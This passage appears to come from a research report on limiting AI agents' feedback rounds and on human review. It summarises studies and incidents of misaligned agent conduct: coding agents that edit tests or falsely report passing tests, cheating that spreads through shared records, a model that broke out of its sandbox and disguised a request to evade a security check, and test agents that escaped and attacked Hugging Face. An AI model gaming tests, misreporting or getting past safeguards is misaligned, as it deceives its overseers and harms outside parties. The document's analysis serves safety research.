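Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested how pressure affects coding agents. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with four tests that matched the specification and one that contradicted it, so no honest solution could pass all five. For example, a palindrome checker had to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a solution had to pass every test to be accepted. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote code to fit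 the faulty test.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The table shows how these three models responded to pressure.

| Condition | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| No pressure | 68% |
| Repeated failure and criticism | 86% |
| Threat of shutdown | 67% |

The preregistered analysis combined both kinds of pressure, and the combined effect did not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The separate result for repeated failure is exploratory and needs replication.

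A threat of shutdown is the condition most like an announced end, so its lack of effect is weak evidence against front-loading. This result may not apply to a cap, because a line such as "3 rounds remaining" looks like ordinary software output, while models may recognise a dramatic threat as part of a test, as Ozer and Nti suggest.

Half of the attempts included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. The notice reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75% but had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. In a later extension, it reduced cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 attempts, with or without the notice. At least for some models, such a notice is therefore an unreliable substitute for actual review.

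One added sentence worked far better than the notice. It told the agent to follow the specification over a conflicting test, leave that test failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts with this instruction, even under repeated failure. The models that had cheated did so in 88% of the matching attempts without it. Developers should probably try this before tightening a cap, although they can write such an instruction only for conflicts they foresee.

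Asking a model whether it would cut corners is a poor way to predict its behaviour under a cap. Ozer and Nti also gave the models hypothetical dilemmas, some involving time pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the shortcut in all 200 of its dilemmas.

The timing of an announcement may also matter. In another part of the study, the models chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A sentence about pressure made them discount later rewards 2.8 times as steeply when it appeared in a new conversation, and 12.6 times as steeply when it followed an earlier set of answers. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated questions as a request for different answers. A countdown before every round might therefore affect an agent differently from a single statement of the limit at the start.

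### Failures that build up inside a run

Ozer and Nti assigned repeated failure as a condition, but in a real loop failures accumulate. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal sign of accumulating failure in three open models. They had the models write short stories, with no mention of hacking, in which everyday tasks such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data were going well or badly. The average difference between the models' internal activations on the two sets gave a measurable signal, which the researchers call task badness.

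The signal rose as a message reported more failed attempts, then levelled off at about ten. Increasing the test running time reported in the same message had no comparable effect.

The researchers then tracked the signal turn by turn on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. In Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations during the ten turns before a hack, but barely changed over the same stretch in runs without a hack. After the hack, it fell nearly to its level in runs on solvable tasks. Gemma-4-31B showed a similar but smaller rise on these tasks and none on a set of business assignments. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to hack.

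The researchers tested for a causal link by changing the signal directly. On one task where Qwen hacked in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal reduced hacking to 39%, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much eliminated hacking, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. Even the moderate change was about ten times the natural rise before a hack, so that rise probably explains only part of the hacking.

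If failure makes gaming more likely, later rounds of an unsuccessful run are more dangerous than earlier ones, which is a reason to cap the number of rounds. Suppose the chance of gaming is 1% in the first round and grows by one point with each failed round, up to 10%. An agent that keeps failing then has a 14% chance of gaming at least once in five rounds and a 43% chance in ten. If the chance stayed at 2% per round, the figures would be 10% and 18%.

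A limit on failed rounds would fit this evidence better than a limit on all rounds, because an agent that is making progress could continue. The limit would also have to be low, because if the signal levels off after ten failures, a limit of 30 reduces the number of dangerous rounds but still lets the agent reach the dangerous state. Announcing the limit might create the signal earlier, since a failure looks worse with two rounds left than with 40. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did not test this.

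Their signal could also give a trend trigger some advance warning. A fixed threshold would work poorly, because the signal reached the level typical of a hack in 73% of Qwen's runs without one. The signal's rise within a run was more informative and ranked a hacking run above an honest one 77% of the time. Developers need access to the model's activations to measure the signal, which rules out most closed models.

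### Cheating that carries over in the same conversation

Stopping an agent at the cap may not end the problem if the agent later resumes with its old context. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among agents in 17 preregistered experiments. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, and their instructions forbade writing code to pass that test. In most of the experiments, they could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, labeled as accepted or rejected.

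In two experiments, an agent worked on one problem, and then either the same agent or a fresh one got a new problem with an empty record. The table shows how often agents cheated on the new problem.

| Second problem | After an accepted cheat on the first | After an empty record on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

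Starting a new conversation removed most of the carry-over. The remaining gap of 7 points could easily be chance, since each group had at most 168 agents. Clearing the context after a cap or trigger ends a run therefore seems much safer than resuming the session, at least if the agent moves on to a different task.

Continuing the same task is riskier, because the files may still contain the cheat. Vaid's agents often copied a cheat they could see, even when it was labelled as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents shown the reviewed cheats went on to cheat. In another, agents copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. If a scaffold catches a cheat, notes the rejection and continues the run, the agent still has a working example of the cheat.

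It would be safer to restore the files from before the cheat, open a new conversation and remove any description of the exploit from the notes. Agents can work on long tasks even when their history is regularly cleared. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days. At the start of each simulated week, the scaffold cleared the agent's history and kept only the original instructions and a memory file that the agent could edit. However, an agent that forgets which approaches failed may try them again. Removing the record of past failures might also lower the task-badness signal, but no one seems to have measured this.

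Clearing the context can't remove the 32%. Vaid traced much of the cheating in first rounds to a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, although they had seen no earlier cheating. Agents in teams whose instructions omitted it cheated in 4 of 68. Rewriting the instructions would fix much of this problem, which a cap of any length would leave in place.

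Carry-over also doesn't always happen. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents where no submission had an acceptance label, the share of cheating agents reached 30% on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The label may matter more than the example, although the second problem may also have offered less temptation. Developers can respond by withholding acceptance messages until a check hidden from the agent confirms the work.

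### Finishing early and planning for the end

Agents can also do too little. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that guess which tests an evaluator will run, write a few easy tests of their own and stop as soon as these pass. In an extreme example that Fu takes from DeepMind research, an agent tests only that a function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

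Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agent exploits no loophole and edits no tests. The result can be much the same for the user, since the visible tests pass but the real requirement is still unmet. A cap has no effect on such a run, which ends long before the limit. Fu reports that forcing the agent to continue helps a lot, so a minimum number of rounds may be useful for these agents. The post is a practitioner's account and gives no measurements of its own.

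Fu attributes the problem to a model's beliefs about its evaluator, not to scarce rounds. Knowing that few rounds remain could make the problem worse by giving the agent another reason to settle for a minimal solution. But Qwen3.6 often kept running commands after its patch was correct, and knowing the limit might help an agent with that habit finish sooner without losing any useful work.

Chen and colleagues also ran the company simulation for 50 days instead of 500 and told the agents to maximise their cash by the end. If one week counts as a feedback round, this reduces about 71 rounds to 7. No model finished above its starting balance of $1 million, whereas three of the 16 had done so in their best 500-day runs. The researchers conclude that the models are weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. But the test measured only cash and not gaming, and a loss after 50 days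 may be weak evidence of how the shorter horizon changed the agents' behaviour, because a new company has to spend before it earns.

The 500-day runs show more clearly how an agent plans for a known end. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 wrote a cash forecast in which spending on operations fell from $35,000 in week 68 to $7,000 in week 72, the last week of the simulation. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its customer base to zero by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million. Cash at the end was the stated goal, so neither agent was cheating. A real company that gave an agent the same goal and a known end date might get a good final balance but have no customers left. An uncertain end would give the agent more reason to keep investing for later, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

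In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents explicit deadlines and budgets. Each agent had to rebuild a program and used credits to bid for time on a single shared machine. In early versions, time spent negotiating sometimes counted towards the deadline. Some agents then treated negotiation as lost time and avoided it, even though this could lead to a worse schedule. The researchers excluded negotiation time from the deadline in their experiments.

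If agents do less of whatever uses up a limited allowance, a coding agent with few rounds might skip its own tests or ask fewer clarifying questions. This could harm the work even without deliberate gaming. A developer can reduce the risk by not counting tests and clarifying questions towards the limit, as Kumar and colleagues did with negotiation. Their experiments were about bargaining between agents, so they don't show whether tighter budgets lead to more gaming.

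### A direct test of front-loading

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether an announced cap on feedback rounds raises the rate of gaming per round. A fairly simple experiment could compare caps of 5 and 50 rounds, each either announced or hidden.

| Cap | Announced | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | New runs | First five rounds of the hidden 50-round runs |
| 50 rounds | New runs | New runs |

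Only three sets of runs are needed because, as with the replayed coding runs, the first five rounds of a run with a hidden 50-round limit also serve as a run with a hidden five-round limit. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly stopped games after ten periods without telling the agents about the limit.

The most useful comparison is between the first five rounds of the two announced conditions. Their prompts would differ only in the number of rounds, so a higher rate of gaming under the cap of five would be front-loading. Comparing the announced and hidden 50-round runs would show whether mentioning a limit changes behaviour, as the prisoner's dilemma results suggest it might.

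Gaming tends to persist once it starts, so for each round researchers should measure the share of runs that game the proxy among those that hadn't done so before. They should report the last round separately, to distinguish front-loading from the end-of-game behaviour of the Gemini models. They would also need hidden tests to detect shallow work that breaks no rule and to measure how much useful work the agent completed.

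The choice of models and tasks matters too. A model that never cheats, like Claude Opus 5.5 on the contradictory tests, might show no effect, and one that always cheats, like Gemini 3.6 Flash, leaves no room for an increase. The tasks should be possible to finish honestly within five rounds, because an impossible deadline is a separate condition, which a set of longer tasks could test.

The experiment could be small. If the rate without an announcement is 2% per round, about 80 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. At 6% per round, the chance of at least one instance in five rounds would be 27%, far below the 64% for 50 rounds at 2%. The rate would have to reach about 18% per round to cancel the benefit of the shorter cap, and a few dozen runs would be enough to detect a rise that large.

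## What records of deployed agents show

Some working agents have no limit on their rounds. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that could repeat model calls, tool calls or handoffs between agents with no effective limit. Their program flagged 74 loops, and reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

### Loops without a limit

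Retries can easily become endless. The program in the LiteRAG project asks a model for a plan and tries to read the reply. If the format is wrong, it discards the error and asks again, so it would loop indefinitely if the model kept making the same mistake.

Other loops continue until the model's output ends them. When a reply contains neither text nor a tool call, an NVIDIA assistant adds a prompt for a real reply and calls the model again. Each retry lengthens the conversation, so later calls cost more. Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the 68 confirmed loops, unlimited tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no turn limit for 14.

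An outer loop can also run forever if the agent it calls has a cap on turns but nothing limits the number of times the loop calls it.

The scan's precision was 91.9% (68 of 74). All six false alarms were real loops with a limit that the scan had failed to detect, such as a counter outside the loop. The scan's misses are harder to measure. Its first stage always found the same 340 candidates, but a language model then discarded most of them, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs.

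Hou and colleagues also ran two other detectors on the 264 projects that contained candidates, and found seven endless loops that the scan had missed. The scan therefore caught at most 91% (68 of 75) of the endless loops in those projects. They did not run the other detectors on the remaining 6,285 projects. The scan covers only Python code built with eight toolkits.

Fewer than 1% of projects had a confirmed loop that could run forever, but that doesn't mean the rest are safe. The scan accepts a toolkit's default limit, so a project can pass even if its developer never thought about limits, and a loop that stops after a thousand calls can still do a lot of harm. However, the scan shows only that a loop could run forever, not that any did, and the main predicted damage is wasted money and overloaded models. These findings are a good reason to have some cap as protection against bugs, but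 they give little guidance on how low it should be.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's autonomy study measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic calls this period a turn, and one turn can contain many model calls. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

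The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. The later fall may be due to growth in the number of users, which doubled between January and mid-February.

Jellyfish Research, a company that tracks the work of software teams, used Claude Code records from spring 2026 for its study *AI Agent Autonomy*. The study's percentiles show roughly what a time limit would have cut off.

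| Limit on one uninterrupted stretch | Share of stretches over the limit |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 5% |
| 27 minutes | 1% |
| 94 minutes | 0.1% |

The longest 0.1% of stretches averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes), compared with 0.020 for the shortest 90%. But there were so few of them that they produced at most about 2% of all commits:

(0.001 × 0.404) / (0.9 × 0.020) ≈ 2.2%

A 94-minute limit would therefore have lost little work overall, even if the scaffold had discarded everything in the stretches it ended, but the loss would have been concentrated in a few large jobs. A fixed limit also ends a larger share of stretches as people give agents longer work. In Anthropic's data, a 25-minute limit would have ended fewer than one stretch in a thousand in September, but more than one in a thousand by January.

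Running time and number of turns measure different things in deployed agents too. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another that checked on something every ten minutes. A two-hour limit would have stopped the first agent while it was doing nothing risky. If each check takes one turn, a 50-turn cap would let the second run for more than eight hours.

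Most of these stretches end without any cap. Claude often stops by itself, most commonly to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On complex tasks, it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. These pauses work like human checkpoints only when the model recognises that it needs help. Claude classified the reasons for its own stops, so the 35% figure is approximate.

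Capability tests give much larger figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. METR's scale measures how long a task would take a skilled person, not how long the agent runs, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 45 minutes. It does suggest that people could give agents much longer tasks than most do now. People are already starting to do so. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex, estimates that the share of individual users who gave it at least one task worth eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

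None of these usage studies shows whether longer runs did more harm. Anthropic employees intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The models, the product and the users' skills all changed over those months, and no comparable group kept the old level of supervision, so the figures can't show that intervening less was safe or that intervening more would have helped.

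### Stopping a long-running model and starting it again

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped, reviewed and resumed its use of a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first gave its own staff limited access to the model.

In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, the goal of a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to post to GitHub. After searching for an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

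The conflicting instructions might explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but they don't excuse getting past the block. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but stopping the model could not make the result private again because other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited the post.

A cap of less than an hour would have prevented the post, but it would also have ended most of the work the model was designed for. A limit on attempts to get past the same block would probably have interrupted much less of that work. The scaffold could have paused the run after a few failures so that a person could decide whether the model should have access.

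In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked the request, the model disguised it to evade the check. Each step could look acceptable alone, although the model's comments and reasoning openly described what it was doing.

OpenAI paused internal use after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue, so the pause need not lose any work. The monitor combines a stopping rule with a human checkpoint, though the checkpoint depends on the user looking carefully.

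To test the safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. One was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine. The command timed out before it could run, so its low rating may be partly due to luck.

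These reruns are weaker evidence than the replays of coding runs, because the model chose its actions anew and might have behaved better by chance. OpenAI had also changed the model and the monitoring. Running the old model with the new monitor, and the new model without it, would help separate their effects.

OpenAI then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but didn't say how many runs that covered, so the rate of such incidents is hard to estimate. It also gave no figures for false alarms or for work lost during the pause, although it described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative.

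### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, OpenAI began containing a different group of agents, which had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit security flaws and did not have the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The incident therefore shows how agents behaved in real computer systems, but not in ordinary commercial use.

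The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about earlier agents. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline. |
| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new shared message board and reach the internet. |
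| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links it to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |

OpenAI noticed the activity about eleven days after the first message on the board and six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face was faster, stopping the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

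OpenAI had therefore already stopped, reviewed and resumed these tests once, between 5 and 7 July. It fixed the weaknesses it had found, but new agents found another within days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. In its review, OpenAI seems to have dealt with the faulty software without establishing why the agents were exploiting it or whether they would try again. By contrast, after pausing the long-running model, OpenAI tested whether it would repeat its misbehaviour before restoring access.

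The alert on 27 June also shows that a scaffold or monitor can detect a problem without stopping the run if staff are free to let it continue. A rule agreed in advance could have paused the test whenever agents gained access to a system outside it. That would have caused some unnecessary pauses, but interrupting a test is usually less disruptive than interrupting a service that customers depend on.

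### What companies disclose

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note.

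A larger restriction was that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not investigate how OpenAI responded or whether its planned fixes would work. The record of who noticed what inside the company therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

Public accounts can also change. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the duration in its own reconstruction. Such corrections are normal in an investigation, but they make early figures a poor basis for setting a limit.

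Selective disclosure is harder to correct. An attack on another company is difficult to keep quiet, but when a cap prevents one, there is nothing to report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during tests. One disclosure may have prompted the others, so their timing doesn't show that such incidents suddenly became more common.

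METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address it. Their findings would help explain an incident, but estimating how much a limit helps also requires data on runs in which nothing went wrong. A developer could randomly assign similar agent runs to different limits, then publish the number of runs, incidents, stops and finished tasks in each group.

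### Limits on one agent and on a group

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were supposed to work separately, so a limit on each one might have seemed enough.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's count as 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Spread evenly over 700 agents, that is about 25 actions each. The real distribution was surely uneven, and the count leaves out much of what the agents did elsewhere. Still, a cap of 50 actions per agent could have left a large part of an attack like this untouched.

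The number of agents matters even when they don't cooperate. The table shows the chance that at least one agent finds a way out of the test environment, assuming a 0.01% chance on each turn.

| | 100 turns per agent | 10 turns per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 agents | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The tighter cap reduces the average number of discoveries tenfold in both rows. But if agents can share what they find, one discovery may be enough for all of them. Keeping the group's risk at 1% would allow only about 100 turns in total, or one turn for every ten agents, too few for the group to be useful.

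By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had finished, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, which contributed to a sharp fall in activity. Limits on individual runs can therefore slow a group. But further launches on 10 and 11 July had added new agents, and what earlier agents had learned remained on the message board. Vaid found similar spread through shared records in smaller-scale experiments.

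Having little budget left may also make an agent more useful to a group. Some agents looked for others that were running low and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin the recruited agents' own tasks. This suggests that developers should test announced caps on groups as well as single agents. It doesn't prove that scarcity made the recruited agents agree, since the recruiters chose them because they had little budget left.

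Groups of agents are becoming common in ordinary work too. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at once at some point in one week of June 2026. The heaviest 1% of users there ran at least about 71 hours of agent work per day. A one-hour cap on each agent would still allow a user to run 71 hours of work by starting 71 agents. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time.

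A total budget for the group would close that loophole and help control cost. For rare but serious discoveries, it seems more important to keep agents from sharing resources they don't need and to have an alarm that stops all of them. A monitor could pool its readings across agents. As the attack grew, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, so a count of agents working outside their tasks would have risen steeply even if no single run looked unusual for long.

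The developer must also decide which agents belong to the group. The agents came from several launches and used two different models, so a separate limit for each launch or model could have missed the total. They all used the same internal service. Taking it offline, as OpenAI did on 5 July, stops everything that depends on it, including unrelated work. Fewer than one in ten of the agents launched in these tests used the message board, so a general stop would have ended mostly harmless runs. OpenAI could run the tests again, so the loss would have been small.

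## Human checkpoints: what reviewers catch and what review costs

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five autonomy levels by the user's role and lists the controls each level must include. These descriptions imply when review happens.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | Required controls | When review happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans | User requests or approves each action | Before each action |
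| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Either side can hand over work, and both see progress | On the plan, then at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Ways to give detailed feedback | On the plan, then when the agent asks or the user requests changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or faces a consequential action | Approval of consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | Before those actions, only when the agent asks |
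| 5. Observer | Plans and does everything | Emergency off switch | Afterwards, from activity logs |

At level 1, an employee asks the company's agent for a draft and publishes it herself. At level 4, the agent publishes ordinary posts on its own but asks before it names a competitor, so review can prevent a harmful first post only if the approval conditions cover it. At level 5, the employee reads the log the next morning, after readers have seen the posts, so her review can't prevent the first harmful one.

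Graded scales like this one date back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. They suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run with a given model, tools and environment. Evaluators would test the agent first without help, then with increasing amounts of help, and classify it by the least help it needs to succeed. This would show whether the agent can finish the work alone, but not whether letting it do so is safe. For example, if the test measured success by engagement, an agent that got a high score by exaggerating would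 qualify for level 5.

Levels 4 and 5 can also be more similar in risk than they look. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval. They leave open how to stop level 4 approvals from becoming meaningless.

### Handing a decision over and taking it back

An approval checkpoint works only if the reviewer responds. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002, reposted in 2011) studied this problem in a University of Southern California research group that used software assistants for more than six months. The assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered their users as speakers. An assistant often couldn't tell whether its user would reach a meeting on time, so it had to either guess or ask the user and keep the other attendees waiting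 for a reply that might never come.

An early version committed to one choice or the other and failed badly. Its replacement used plans that combine three kinds of step: the agent decides (A), a person decides (H), or the agent changes the arrangements to buy time (D). Under the plan HDA, the agent asks its user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and finally decides by itself. The agents chose plans by weighing the quality of the decision against how much they would interrupt the user and delay the team.

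The best plan depends on how quickly waiting becomes costly, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a person's decision is worth Δ more than the agent's, the person answers at a rate of ρ per hour, and after t hours another hour of waiting costs w(t). If ρ is constant and w never falls, the agent should keep waiting as long as

ρ · Δ > w(t)

If Δ is $60 and the person takes two hours to answer on average, then ρ is 0.5 and the expected benefit of waiting is $30 per hour. If waiting costs a steady $10 an hour, the agent should wait for the answer however long it takes. If it costs $40 an hour, the agent should decide without asking. If the hourly cost starts at zero and rises by $10 every hour, the agent should ask, wait up to three hours, and decide alone if no answer has come. The person would answer within that time in 78% of cases.

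This hourly rule doesn't work overnight, because the chance of an answer is near zero at 2 a.m. and high at 8 a.m. The agent has to compare whole plans instead. Suppose the agent gets stuck at 11 p.m., its reviewer returns at 8 a.m., and the reviewer's decision is still worth $60 more than the agent's.

| Blocked action | Cost of waiting per hour | Cost by 8 a.m. | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a draft for next week | $0 | $0 | Wait and work on other drafts |
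| Publish a post about tomorrow's news | $2 | $18 | Wait |
| Correct a wrong price in a live advert | $20 | $180 | Pause the advert, then wait |

In the last row, waiting for the reviewer costs more than the reviewer's judgment is worth, so an agent that could only wait or correct the price would correct it. Pausing the advert (a D step) stops most of the loss and leaves the correction to a person.

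It is dangerous for an agent to take a decision back from a reviewer if it asked because the action was irreversible. The value of review must then include the serious mistakes a reviewer would prevent. A 1% chance of a $100,000 mistake adds $1,000 to Δ, far more than a night's delay costs in any row of the table. For such actions, a reviewer's silence should never count as approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends blocking actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Some users of the Californian assistants also wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would come to them, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that the assistants could not override.

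### How often people catch a bad action

The calculation assumes that a person makes a better decision than the agent, which depends on whether the person examines the proposed action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people's tendency, after many prompts, to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But they often reject a plan because they want something different, so a rejection doesn't necessarily show that they spotted a danger.

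*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a laboratory study of people supervising a coding agent, distinguishes how careful people think they were, what checking they did, and whether they found and fixed a defect. Approval figures mix these together. Participants worked through six programming tasks, some with an obvious planted defect, some with a hidden one and some with none. Because the researchers planted the defects, they knew what a good reviewer should have found.

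Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time. A classifier model that reviews actions in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the classifier the default. Even so, the gap is too large for these problems to explain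 easily.

In the published counts, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those (5%). Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the classifier's doubtful cases might look harder, but the experiment didn't test that. No false-alarm rate was reported, so the results don't show how much safe work the classifier blocked.

Reviewers did considerably better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions; 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the actions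 that a model had flagged. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| | Approve every action | Model filters prompts | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

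People who wrote rules set 81% of them to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the actions the assistant asked about. They may have wanted some of these actions, since a person can reasonably want something they didn't request. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

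Requiring approval for every action reduced helpfulness slightly. Participants in that group let through 94.1% of the necessary actions. On average, they each blocked fewer than one of the 11 necessary actions and about four of the seven unrequested ones.

It is unclear why Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's sessions were short, which left little time for fatigue, and the prompts described each action in plain language, whereas a developer often sees only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched approvals off or allowed everything. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

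Supervision can also improve decisions while leaving more tasks unfinished. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or biased defaults. The supervisors fell for these designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected. Some missed the agent's actions because they had to keep switching between its written plan and the screen it was operating.

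### When earlier answers were good

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Unlike fatigue, it can affect a reviewer who is well rested.

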